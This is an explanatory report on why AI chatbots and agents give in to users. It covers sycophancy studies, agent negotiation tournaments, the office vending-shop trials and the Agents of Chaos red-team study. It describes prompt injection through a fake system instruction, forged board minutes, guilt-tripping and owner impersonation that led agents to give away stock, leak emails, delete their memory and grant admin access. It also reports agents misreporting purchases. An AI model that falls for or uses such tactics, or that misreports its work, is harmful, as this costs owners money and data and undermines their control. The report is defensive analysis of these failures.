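None of these experiments isolates friendliness, because none compares a model with a friendlier version of itself. Warmth training comes closest to that comparison, and in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment it made models yield to false beliefs only about 3 or 4 percentage points more often. Social pressure often shifts models' answers by tens of percentage points even without warmth training. The measures aren't directly comparable, but a warm tone probably explains only a small part of why chatbots yield. The broader training that makes them helpful could explain much more. A developer could test this by training versions of one model that differ only in how strongly the training rewards agreeable answers.

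### When yielding is right

Users could not correct a chatbot that never changed its answer. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) points out that a model could score well on a sycophancy test by ignoring everything the user says.

A user's objection can be evidence that an answer is wrong even if the user gives no reasons. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. If users object to a tenth of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, it receives 18 objections, 10 of them justified. In this example, an objection raises the chance that the answer was wrong from 20% to 56%, so the chatbot has good reason to check its work.

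In the FlipFlop experiment, the simulated user objected to every answer, so an objection was no evidence of whether the answer was wrong. The same is true of an attacker's objection. A customer who wants a refund outside the rules will dispute a correct statement of those rules as firmly as an honest customer disputes a mistake. The chatbot can't easily tell the two customers apart by how they object, so it has to check the facts.

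*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) proposes separate measures for two ways a model can change its answer. Unsupported yielding is giving up a correct answer when the user pushes back without new information. Rational updating is correcting a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence.

Seo and colleagues tested how models respond to both right and wrong opinions from users. Averaged over nine topics, a wrong opinion made models abandon about 20% of their correct answers, and a right one led them to correct about 53% of their mistakes. Larger models were better at resisting wrong opinions but no better at correcting their own errors when the user's opinion was also wrong.

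Making a model less likely to follow users' suggestions tends to make it less likely to follow trustworthy sources too. Claude Opus 5 followed the user's suggestion only 21% of the time and a source described as trustworthy only 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Half of the suggestions in this test were correct, so Opus 5 often passed up a chance to fix a mistake. Shapira and colleagues also tried system prompts that warned models against deferring to the user. The more a prompt reduced deference to users, the more it reduced the use of trustworthy sources, even though the prompt didn't mention those sources.

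Kim and Khashabi's results suggest that an operator could get more wrong answers corrected and fewer correct ones abandoned by having a second copy of the model judge a disputed answer without seeing the conversation. The share of wrong answers that models replaced with the challenger's exceeded the share of correct answers they gave up by 24.6 percentage points when they compared two answers as a judge, and by 17.1 when a user confidently asserted the alternative. The second copy would still make some of the same mistakes as the first.

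Another sign of a justified change of answer is that the model redoes the work. Huang and Zhang looked for this on arithmetic problems with known answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed new calculations in 15% of its replies when no one objected, and in 70–91% under most kinds of civil pressure. Roughly nine in ten of the recalculated replies under pressure ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 seldom reached the right answer this way. When a user confidently stated the opposite answer, it switched in 98% of the replies that showed no new working, and it gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones.

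## Simulated bargaining between AI agents

Bargaining lets researchers measure how much each concession costs, which they can't do by counting a chatbot's wrong answers. Several research groups have had AI agents bargain with one another, often thousands of times, and compared what the agents earned.

### A tournament of warm and ruthless agents

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson et al., 2025) reports the main test of whether warmth is a weakness, a tournament that MIT researchers ran in February 2025. They recruited 253 people to write instructions for negotiating agents. The agents all ran on GPT-4o mini, so only their instructions differed. Each agent negotiated with all the others in three settings. In the first, a buyer and a seller haggled over the price of a chair. The other two, one between a landlord and a tenant and one between a recruiter and a job candidate, involved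 several terms, so both sides could gain by giving way on what mattered less to them. Either side could walk away without a deal.

To measure warmth, the researchers had GPT-4.5, another OpenAI model, score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for how much it emphasized being friendly, sympathetic and sociable. GPT-4.5 scored dominance, meaning assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests, the same way. As a check, one researcher independently rated some of the instructions. The scores reflected how the agents talked, since agents with warmer instructions expressed gratitude much more often.

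The first version of the study covers about 120,000 negotiations. The table shows what its regressions imply for agents at opposite ends of the warmth scale, both with no emphasis on dominance.

| Outcome | Warmth 0 | Warmth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deal, chair | 55% | 73% |
| Chance of a deal, several terms | 57% | 73% |
| Average points, several terms, all negotiations | 1,199 | 1,458 |
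| Average points, several terms, deals only | 1,804 | 1,744 |
| Value claimed, chair, all negotiations | 20.4 | 25.3 |
| Value claimed, chair, deals only | 37.0 | 33.5 |

Warm agents reached many more deals. When there were several terms to settle, they earned about 22% more overall, despite earning about 3% less per deal. According to the paper's abstract, warm agents claimed less value once they had a deal, but its tables support this only for the negotiations with several terms, because the differences in the chair negotiations could be due to chance.

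A slightly higher closing rate makes up for a 3% loss per deal. If a failed negotiation is worth nothing, an agent that closes 80% of its negotiations would break even by closing 83%. Warm agents may also have earned less per deal without conceding more readily. They probably closed some difficult negotiations that cold agents would have lost, and those deals may have been on poorer terms, which would lower the warm agents' average.

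The tournament is therefore good evidence against the idea that a warm manner is a weakness in itself. But the benefit came from opponents who might otherwise have walked away. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, quotes Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, as cautioning that warmth may matter less if one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may stay however badly the other treats it. Similarly, if a customer has already decided to buy, warmth can't win the sale, and any discount that comes with it only loses the seller money.

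The warmth scores also measured tone more than how softly an agent bargained. The agent "Mr. Nice Guy" scored 95 for warmth and 25 for dominance. Its instructions were to thank the other side sincerely and often, but also to offer $0 for a table. "Therapist 2.0" scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that its instructions were to put rapport first but also to "get every drop of value you can", and that it reached deals and claimed value. "The Art of the Deal", which scored 0 for warmth and 100 for dominance, struggled because other agents kept walking away.

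Participants chose their own instructions, so the warm ones may have been better in other ways too. One agent that scored 0 on both scales had been told only to "Be the worst negotiator possible", which explains its poor results better than its coldness does. Warmth and dominance together explained less than 1% of the variation in what agents earned. The published version of the study, from June 2026, covers more than 180,000 negotiations and still finds that warm agents did better.

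For most agents this tested ordinary use, because their opponents weren't designed to beat them in particular. One entry, "Inject+Voss", did attack a specific weakness, the model's readiness to follow instructions. It sent the other agent what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one, with an assurance that the reply would stay hidden. It then used the reply to hold out for the best offer. No agent claimed more value, but it ranked in the bottom 4% on its opponents' ratings of the experience. Comparing how often warm and cold agents fell for this trick would be a much more direct test of whether warmth makes an agent exploitable.

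The tournament also can't show how agents trained to be warm would negotiate. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, training a model to be warm caused more errors than prompting it to be, and trained warmth might likewise be a greater disadvantage in a negotiation. It is also unclear how the agents would do against people. By the time of the paper's first version, 259 people had bargained with them, and people's ratings of the experience tended to agree with those of AI opponents (a correlation of 0.54). But Vaccaro and colleagues didn't yet have enough of these negotiations to rank the agents.

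### How splitting the difference rewards an extreme opening

Meeting an opponent halfway is a more obvious weakness than a friendly tone. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) found that both buyers and sellers tended to propose a price midway between the last two offers. An opponent can exploit this seemingly fair habit by making a more extreme offer, which moves the midpoint in its favor.

*How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) gives figures for a negotiation over an apartment between two GPT-4o agents. The seller's target was $2,550 and the buyer's was $1,530. Suppose the buyer opens at its target and then keeps offering the midpoint between its own last offer and the seller's price, while the seller doesn't move. Each new offer closes half of the remaining gap. If the seller asks A and the buyer opens at B, the buyer's offer after n splits is:

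A − (A − B) / 2<sup>n</sup>

| Seller's opening price | Buyer's offer after one split | Buyer's offer after two splits | Final price in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,550 | $2,040 | $2,295 | $2,150 |
| $2,750 | $2,140 | $2,445 | $2,450 |

Under this rule, adding $200 to the opening price gains the seller $100 after one split and $150 after two. In the study, it gained $300. The close match between $2,445 and $2,450 may be a coincidence, since this is a single example and the real agents didn't follow the rule exactly. A buyer who kept splitting the difference would end up paying almost the full asking price, however high it was. To prevent this, the buyer needs a maximum price that doesn't depend on what the seller asks.

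When sellers opened with a high price, final prices rose, yet the buyer agents seemed more satisfied in 32 of 50 cases. As the buyer, o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, got a lower price than GPT-4o in 35 of 50 cases with the same opening price. When the seller of the apartment opened at $2,850, GPT-4o paid $2,400 and o1 paid $1,950.

It isn't clear that more capable models are less swayed by opening offers. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that when frontier models negotiated with each other, final prices clustered near the first proposal. In simulated supply contracts, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found a correlation of 0.91 between the quantity a buyer first proposed and the quantity in the final contract, though the link was weaker when the seller opened. Such correlations can exaggerate the effect, because sensible negotiators already consider what the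 other side will accept when they choose an opening offer. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) avoids this problem by setting the seller's opening price directly, and found that higher openings generally led to higher final prices.

Some agents concede past the midpoint. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), sellers running on small OpenAI models often revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against their instructions. Pairs of humans settled at about $230,000, the middle of the range both sides could accept. GPT-4.1 mini tended towards $225,000, the seller's minimum, whether it was buying or selling.

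An extreme opening can also backfire, as it did for "The Art of the Deal". But *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) found that simple statistical agents earned more than people or language models by making aggressive offers that others often rejected. They must have lost little when an offer was rejected, so extreme openings should be most profitable against a system that lets people try again, such as a sales chatbot that forgets each customer when the chat ends.

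### Markets with many agents

An agent that shops for someone can also lose by choosing the wrong seller. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built to study this. Some agents shopped for customers, and others sold for Mexican restaurants or contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

The researchers gave some businesses dishonest descriptions that claimed fake awards or thousands of happy customers, warned of food poisoning at competitors, or contained commands telling the shopping agent which business to choose. These descriptions hardly affected Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, though the most forceful commands sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were much easier to manipulate, and such commands often redirected all their payments.

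Sonnet 4.5 resisted lies, but like every other model it favoured the first offer it received. The models chose that offer 60–100% of the time, and GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 always chose it in some tests, so a seller can exploit them just by replying quickly.

It is less certain how much customers lose when their agents take the first offer. In a companion test of search order, the businesses were identical, so customers lost nothing. But Bansal and colleagues suspect that the habit helps explain why customers did worse when their agents had more businesses to choose from. Raising the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. An agent that settles quickly may please a user who wants the job done, but the experiment didn't test whether training for user-friendliness causes the habit.

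Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real belongings, whereas the customers and restaurants in that market were invented. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and how their agents should bargain. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking anyone for approval, and the employees then exchanged the goods. Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of these, each person had an even chance of getting an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the more capable Claude Opus 4.5.

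Some employees wanted their agents to be nice to colleagues, while one asked his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Aggressive instructions made no reliable difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices. After adjusting for asking price, the gap was about $1. Both that gap and the extra $0.56 that aggressive buyers paid could be due to chance.

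This fits the tournament's finding that tone has little effect on price, but it is weaker evidence. Anthropic compared people who gave aggressive instructions with everyone else, so it didn't test friendly instructions separately. People also chose their own instructions. The experiment could have missed a modest effect, since even $1 is 8% of the median price of $12.

The choice of model mattered more. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. An Opus agent asked $75 for a broken folding bike, got an offer of $55, and sold it for $65 after suggesting they split the difference. A Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

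People didn't notice when they had the weaker agent. They gave the two models' deals nearly identical fairness ratings. A company therefore can't rely on complaints to reveal that its agent is losing money. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports similar losses in simulated shopping, where buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more. In one case, an agent paid $900 for an iPhone although its user had hoped to spend $500.

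Project Deal involved real goods, but little was at stake. The traders were colleagues with $100 each, and Anthropic didn't make the market especially competitive, so few had much reason to look for an agent's weaknesses. The newest models may also be harder to beat than most of the models in these simulations. *PieArena* (2026) found that GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained business students in negotiations from their own course.

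### Cooperation in repeated games

In theory, niceness is a good strategy in a long series of prisoner's dilemmas but not in a very short one. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested whether language models take this into account. In their main tournaments, an OpenAI model and a Google model played against ten classic strategies, including tit for tat. Each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round, and the models knew that chance. After each of the first four phases, successful strategies could gain copies and unsuccessful ones could lose them.

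When matches had a 10% chance of ending after each round, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both cooperated in more than 85% of their moves. GPT-4o mini grew from two copies to three, while Gemini stayed at two. When the chance of ending was 75%, matches lasted 1.3 rounds on average. Gemini's cooperation fell to 2.2%, but GPT-4o mini's rose to 95.7%. GPT-4o mini died out by the third phase, and Gemini ended with 16 of the 24 places.

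GPT-4o mini averaged 2.17 points a move and Gemini averaged 2.21. This small difference probably understates the points lost by cooperating, because Gemini's average seems to include the last phases, when only strategies that opened by defecting were left and each move earned about 1 point.

Forgiveness did less harm in another tournament, in which three language models played against each other and against two other strategies, one statistical and one random. After an opponent had exploited it, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated again 63% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Gemini. Yet Claude grew from four copies to five, while GPT-4o mini fell from four to three. All three language models cooperated more than 90% of the time, so Claude rarely had an exploitation to forgive. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and they used small models that are now old.

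Newer models vary widely in how often they cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models played 38 games, and their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A developer's earlier models don't reliably predict how cooperative its later ones will be. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8% to 57%. An operator who upgrades to a newer model may therefore get an agent that cooperates much more or much less than the old one.

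A cooperative model is easiest to exploit in the last round, because it can't retaliate afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of last rounds. Gemini 3 Pro always defected in the last round, often after cooperating until then, which exploits any partner that is still cooperating.

Some models also cooperate when they have no lasting relationship to protect. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) told open models that their partner would change between rounds. Several still cooperated more than 80% of the time, compared with 28.5% for people in the same situation. The models may have learned from their training text that cooperating is admirable, so this needn't be an effect of making them agreeable.

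It is also unclear whether a model that cooperates in these games is a soft bargainer. Affonso concludes that cooperation and soft bargaining are unrelated, because models asked for between 32% and 51% of the money on offer however cooperative they were. But Anthropic's models, which included the most cooperative, asked for 32–41%, and OpenAI's newest models asked for more, so there may be some connection. A company can haggle with its sales agent to test whether it will hold a price.

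## Reports from deployed chatbots and agents

Anthropic's office shop is the best-documented case of people haggling with an agent selling real goods. Anthropic ran it with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. Andon's staff filled the fridge, and customers wrote to the agent on Slack. The agent, Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the goods and could change any price at any time.

The shop lost money partly because the agent gave in to customers. It let them use discount codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also offered Anthropic employees 25% off, and one employee asked whether this was wise when employees made up 99% of its customers. The agent called this an excellent point and announced a plan to abolish the codes, but started offering them again within days.

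Other mistakes had little to do with being agreeable. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, when six cans cost $15 online in the US. The agent only promised to keep the request in mind, whereas an agent whose only fault was eagerness to please would have ordered the drinks. For a time, the agent also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

The shop's value fell most steeply when the agent bought many metal cubes and priced them below cost. It readily accommodated customers who wanted cubes, but it also quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Helpfulness training, which Anthropic suspected was to blame, therefore explains the discounts better than it explains the shop's total loss. Nobody ran the same shop with a less accommodating model, so we don't know how much of the loss came from giving in to customers.

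### Better tools and a lenient supervisor

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent got a web browser, customer records, a stock list that always showed what each item had cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also instructed it to research prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. A second agent, named Seymour Cash, was added as chief executive. Seymour Cash set sales targets, and under its rules all financial decisions needed its approval and profit margins under 50% were banned.

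After the supervisor arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of giveaways halved. But the supervisor also approved many requests to treat customers leniently, about eight times as many as the more than 100 it turned down. It tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale. Refunds and credits may therefore have replaced some of the discounts and giveaways. Anthropic doesn't give the total value of these concessions, so it is unclear how much less the shop was giving away.

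Anthropic concludes that the supervisor didn't help much and may have been a hindrance. It ran on the same model as the shop agent and shared many of its blind spots. Anthropic says that requiring the agent to research prices was among its most effective changes, and that the research tools also helped. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, because the changes overlapped. But it is plausible, since a customer's pleading can't change a wholesale price the agent has just looked up. After the changes, the shop rarely had a week in which it lost money.

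Later, while the shop agent was holding a vote on the supervisor's name, an employee claimed that their whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", a suggestion from a colleague called Mihir, and the agent believed this without evidence. When the employee proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", the agent announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive, and Anthropic had to intervene. Other employees tried to buy gold bars below the market price.

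Anthropic suspects that many of these problems also came from training the models to be helpful, which made them do business like "a friend who just wants to be nice". This explanation is more convincing for the discounts than for the election, where the agent's mistake was to accept a claim it hadn't checked. Even a cold, suspicious agent would have needed a reliable way to count votes.

### The newsroom trial

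In November 2025, Anthropic let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* try both versions of the shop. Joanna Stern, who looked after the machine, described the result in an article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima. The first version followed its rules while only a handful of people could write to it, before nearly 70 journalists joined the chat.

One of them, Katherine Long, spent more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. The agent eventually announced a free-for-all that was meant to last a day. Another journalist told it that it was breaking a company rule he had invented, and demanded that it stop charging. The agent set every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then, it was more than $1,000 in debt.

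A week into the trial, Anthropic brought in the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and the supervisor. At first it refused price cuts and special orders. Long then produced a forged document stating that the shop's mission included "fun, joy and excitement", along with minutes of a board meeting that never took place. According to the minutes, the board had suspended the supervisor's authority and all sales for profit. The shop agent passed this on to the supervisor, which accepted it after some discussion, and everything was free again.

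Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested the agent may have lost track of its goals as the conversation filled its context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. Anthropic also said the model had fewer guardrails than its public models. However, more guardrails might not have protected the snack inventory.

Unlike most customers in a human-run shop, the attackers could try as often as they liked, lost nothing when an attempt failed, and could share what they had learned. On the podcast Latent Space, Andon's founders discussed why real humans are "out of distribution" for simulated agents, meaning that people do things the simulations don't include, such as forging board minutes.

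Friendliness may explain why the agent kept listening for 140 messages, but it doesn't explain well why the forged minutes worked, because a strict employee who believed them would also have obeyed. The size of the loss had more to do with poor access controls, since the agent could set any price, even zero, without a check outside the model. A checkout program that rejected prices below cost would have stopped the Soviet story, the invented rule and the forged minutes from working.

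### Newer shops in 2026

Andon Labs has since opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Sweden, where AI agents make the decisions and people do the physical work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes Andon chief executive Lukas Petersson on how well the original machine now runs: "I don't actually think humans can do much better." Petersson has an obvious interest in saying so, and the article doesn't report the shop's profits or how many discounts it gives.

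The article describes a new attempt to trick an agent. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 *Fortune* journalists tested an Andon agent responsible for getting supplies for attendees. It refused to order guns, marijuana or edible insects. One editor used Claude to forge a letter on hotel notepaper that named senior *Fortune* staff and presented a request as officially approved, but the agent rejected that too.

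The *Fortune* agent did better than the newsroom agents, which were fooled by forged documents, but the tests weren't equally hard. Petersson described the *Fortune* attempts as efforts to get illegal goods, and even the first office shop had refused orders for sensitive items. Lichtenberg doesn't mention anyone haggling over a price. The agent mainly struggled to handle dozens of requests at once. It lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when they weren't.

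### Customer service

Reports about customer-service chatbots are much less detailed. In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa discusses a small British business whose chatbot had no authority to offer discounts. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading it to offer one and then raise it to 80%, and the chatbot produced a coupon code. The Ukrainian news site dev.ua reports that the discount started at 25% and that the order was for about £8,000 of goods. If that was the price before the discount, the discount was worth about £6,400.

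The owner cancelled the order, and the customer threatened to sue. According to the owner, the customer had asked the chatbot to demonstrate its arithmetic by calculating percentages off an imaginary order, then acted impressed. The chatbot's eagerness to impress may have helped the customer, but so may having an hour of unlimited attempts. The only source is the owner's social media post, and no loss has been confirmed.

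A BMW dealership in Toronto lost money in 2026 because of a chatbot error, though nobody had attacked the chatbot. The chatbot offered a customer C$27,162.79 for his used car, exactly what he still owed on it. The Drive reports that the chatbot mistook the debt for the dealership's offer because of an employee's miscommunication. An employee withdrew the offer, but the dealership reinstated it after CBC News called. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) reports that this cost about $7,000 extra.

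The only hint that the chatbot was too agreeable is in a reader's comment under The Autopian's article on the case. According to the comment, the customer asked for $28,000 and the chatbot replied that this "sounds reasonable". But the dealership honoured only the original figure, so its loss came from the misreading, and a blunter chatbot with the same wrong number would have made the same offer.

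The largest of these cases involved Meta's AI support tool for people locked out of their Instagram accounts. Users could ask the tool to email them a password reset link. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that the system failed to check whether the email address belonged to the account. Attackers could therefore have the link sent to their own address and take over any account that lacked two-factor authentication, a second check at login.

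The breach began on 17 April 2026, and Meta discovered it on 31 May. The Maine Attorney General lists 20,225 people as affected. Meta calls its figures an upper limit because some people who reset their passwords may have been the real account owners. According to SecurityWeek, the attackers reportedly sold many high-profile accounts, and the compromised accounts included those of the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora.

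Meta says the AI tool "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in separate code. The company has a motive to defend its AI, but its explanation fits the attack, which needed no flattery or pleading. The tool made account recovery more convenient, and that gave attackers a way in. But its tone didn't matter, because a curt tool with the same bug would have sent the same links, and a working check would have stopped this attack even if the tool was warm.

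### Guilt and weak identity checks

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) give the clearest report of guilt being used against a live agent. They set up six AI agents with email accounts, lasting memory and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also write to it by email or on Discord. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. The study was designed to find possible failures rather than measure how often they would occur.

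One agent, called Ash, published a post naming six researchers without their consent. One of them told Ash that they were extremely upset. Ash apologized and offered to remove the name, but the researcher dismissed this and every later offer as inadequate. Ash then showed the researcher the full document, deleted the researchers' names from its memory files, and agreed to leave the Discord server. It said more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, but kept answering when someone new wrote to it.

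The method was to reject each offer of amends in order to get a larger one. It worked because Ash never judged that it had made up for the mistake. Ash did refuse to delete its whole memory file, even in exchange for forgiveness. The pressure ended when Ash's owner told Ash that the server was its own, and Ash immediately agreed to stay.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues suspect that Ash gave in because its training rewarded being helpful and responding to distress. That is plausible, but this was one conversation with one agent, and the complaint was justified, so offering to remove the name was the right response. Testing whether the later concessions came from training for helpfulness would require repeating the conversation with a less accommodating version of the model, and with a researcher who made the same demands without sounding hurt.

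Northeastern University's *They wanted to put autonomous AI to the test* states that the agents were "easily guilt tripped into divulging information". In one case, a researcher accused an agent named Ash of violating privacy, told it that time was running out, and obtained a list of 124 emails and the full text of nine. But people often got what they asked for without guilt tripping the agents. Two other agents, Doug and Mira, listed files, moved data and ran commands for people who weren't their owners and gave no good reason. A fourth agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal a Social Security number contained in an email, but disclosed it when someone asked for the whole email.

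The most damaging attack relied on impersonation rather than emotion. A researcher changed their Discord display name to match Ash's owner's. In the original channel, Ash detected the impersonation because the account's permanent ID hadn't changed. When the researcher opened a new private channel, Ash accepted the false identity, deleted its memory and configuration files, and gave the researcher administrative access. Making Ash less friendly wouldn't have helped, because it was obeying someone it had misidentified as its owner.

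In the one case of flattery that Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe, a researcher praised an agent's technical ability and challenged it to send an email with a forged sender address. The agent refused. This fits laboratory experiments in which praise had a weak effect, although the agent might have refused however the request was worded.

The table compares the cases. The last column is a judgement, since nobody tested any of these systems with and without the friendly behaviour.

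| Case | What made the system pleasant or convenient | Who controlled the trigger | What they gained | Would it have held without this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop, first phase | Training to be helpful | Any customer | Discounts and free goods | Probably against requests for discounts |
| Office shop, second phase | The same training | Any customer | Fewer discounts, but more refunds and credits | Unclear |
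| Newsroom shop | The same training | Any journalist in the chat | Nearly all the stock | Probably not against forged documents |
| British shop | A chatbot eager to help and impress | Any visitor | A discount code, but the owner cancelled the order | Possibly |
| Toronto dealership | Instant offers by chat | Nobody, as it was an accident | About $7,000 | No, if it had misread the same figure |
| Instagram | Easy account recovery | Anyone who requested a reset | Control of accounts | Not with a curt tool that had the same bug |
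| Ash and the upset researcher | Training to respond to distress | Anyone with a grievance | Deleted records and a promise to leave | Possibly |
| Ash and the false owner | Little that mattered | Anyone who could open a private channel | Control of the agent | No |

### Which remedies worked

A cap protects a system only if the model can't override it. The office shop relied on AI agents to enforce its minimum margin of 50%, and they could be talked out of their rules. *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine*, Briefly's summary of press coverage, reports that the newsroom's agent was eventually allowed to place orders of up to $80. Such a limit slows spending, but it doesn't cap the total or protect goods already in the machine. Theory favours a fixed limit on total concessions, but none of the reports on the two shops describes one.

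How well approval steps worked depended on who gave the approval and when. The shop's AI supervisor approved about eight out of nine requests for leniency. Human checks caught the mistakes at the British shop and the Toronto dealership, but only after the chatbots had made their offers. Cancelling those offers led to a threatened lawsuit in one case and bad publicity in the other. The Drive notes that Air Canada had to honour a fare rebate in 2024 after its chatbot misinformed a customer. Having a person approve an unusual discount before the customer hears about it is therefore safer, but it makes honest customers wait.

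Anthropic judged that firmer prompts helped with ordinary haggling, but an agent can't learn from them whether a document is real. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues object more broadly that a language model receives its instructions and everybody else's messages as the same kind of text. A prompt can name the agent's owner, but the model has no sure way to verify who is writing. On this view, no prompt wording can replace a check by other software.

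Consulting a second agent has a mixed record as a protection against manipulation. Doug and Mira ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, but Doug refused a researcher's request to move a file while Mira complied. When the two later discussed the requests, Doug warned that the researcher was probing them both, and Mira agreed to stop complying. The warning was useful because Doug had seen the same request made elsewhere. In another test, a researcher claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Doug and Mira congratulated each other on spotting a trick, but both had checked the claim by asking the Discord account that was supposedly stolen.

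The shop's supervisor was even less independent. It talked with the shop agent at length, sometimes all night, and the agent was its source for the forged board decision. A reviewer that saw only the order, the cost and the proposed price would be harder to persuade. Kim and Khashabi suggest a similar check, in which a second copy judges an answer without seeing the conversation, but none of these deployments tried it.

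Identity checks are the most promising remedy for attacks that relied on impersonation, and they don't require a colder tone. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent Discord ID in the agent's instructions so the agent can recognize the owner in any channel. Meta switched off its recovery tool, cancelled the outstanding links and promised to fix the email check before relaunching the tool.

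Strict checks can still make a system less convenient for honest users. When the supposed owner offered a photograph or answers to personal questions as proof, Doug and Mira both refused. This was sensible, because an attacker could have prepared the same evidence. But an owner who really had lost both accounts would have had no way to regain control, and Meta built its recovery tool to help people in that position.

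## Attacks on recommender systems through features made for users

Andon's shop agents gave things away to whoever was writing to them. A recommender system, which chooses the videos, posts or products that people see, learns from all its users, so an attacker can use it to influence people they never contact. A simple recommender starts from a table of which users liked which items. If most people who liked A and B also liked C, it shows C to the next person who likes A and B, and it keeps learning from new behaviour. An attacker may want to promote an item, bury a rival's, or steer what a group of people see. *CheatAgent* (2025) distinguishes two methods. Attackers can poison the system's training data, usually with fake users, or they can change the input to a finished system.

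An attack on a recommender system exploits a user-friendliness adjustment only if it works through a feature developers added for users, such as an explanation, a feedback button or a ranking rule meant to make the service more pleasant. Using fake accounts is not enough, because they can poison a recommender with or without such features.

### Explanations

Many services tell people why they are seeing an item, such as having watched a similar film. A counterfactual explanation is more exact because it names the smallest set of a user's past choices without which the system would not have recommended the item. If a film site recommends *Alien* and names *Blade Runner* and *The Thing*, the user learns that *Alien* would drop off the list without those two. An attacker who reads the explanation learns the same small fact about how the hidden system works.

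Chen, Silvestri and colleagues (2023), in *The Dark Side of Explanations*, designed an attack that collects such facts. Their attacker can't look inside the recommender, but can see part of the record of who liked what, and can request recommendations and explanations for any user. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker trains a copy of the recommender on the visible records. The copy learns rules such as "if a user liked A, B and C, recommend X".
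2. Each explanation provides another training example. If it names A as the reason for X, the copy learns that someone who liked only B and C should not get X. This helps it separate the choices that matter from those that just tend to occur together.
3. The recommender represents each item as a list of numbers. The attacker uses the copy to calculate how the numbers for a chosen item would have to change for real users to see it.
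4. The attacker creates fake users one at a time, giving each the likes that should push the item's numbers furthest in that direction. Once the real system has learned from these users, it recommends the item more often.

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on two neural recommenders, using film ratings from 943 people and business ratings from 31,668, and tried to promote five items at a time. With fake accounts equal to 5% of the users, the attack's best result on the film data was to get at least one of the five items into the top ten recommendations of 0.91% of users, or about nine people for 47 fake accounts. The best rival attack reached 0.86%, and a simple one, in which fake users liked the target and some popular items, reached 0.26%. In the other three combinations of data and recommender, the new attack led by only 0.02 or 0.03 percentage points. Its lead grew to between 0.04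 and 0.06 points with 30% of the training data instead of 80%, although every attack then did worse.

These figures don't show how much the explanations helped, because the rival attacks also received data from the explanations. In the only direct comparison Chen and colleagues made, the copied model was more accurate when it had learned from explanations. They didn't compare the whole attack with and without explanations, or report how often the five items appeared before any attack. The study therefore shows that explanations leak useful information, but not that they make a recommender much more exploitable.

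The assumption that an attacker can get explanations for any user also gives the attacker more access than is likely. *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes attacks from outside as more realistic than those that need inside knowledge, but on most sites an outsider would see only the explanations shown to their own accounts. A service that keeps this restriction makes the attack harder without removing anything honest users need.

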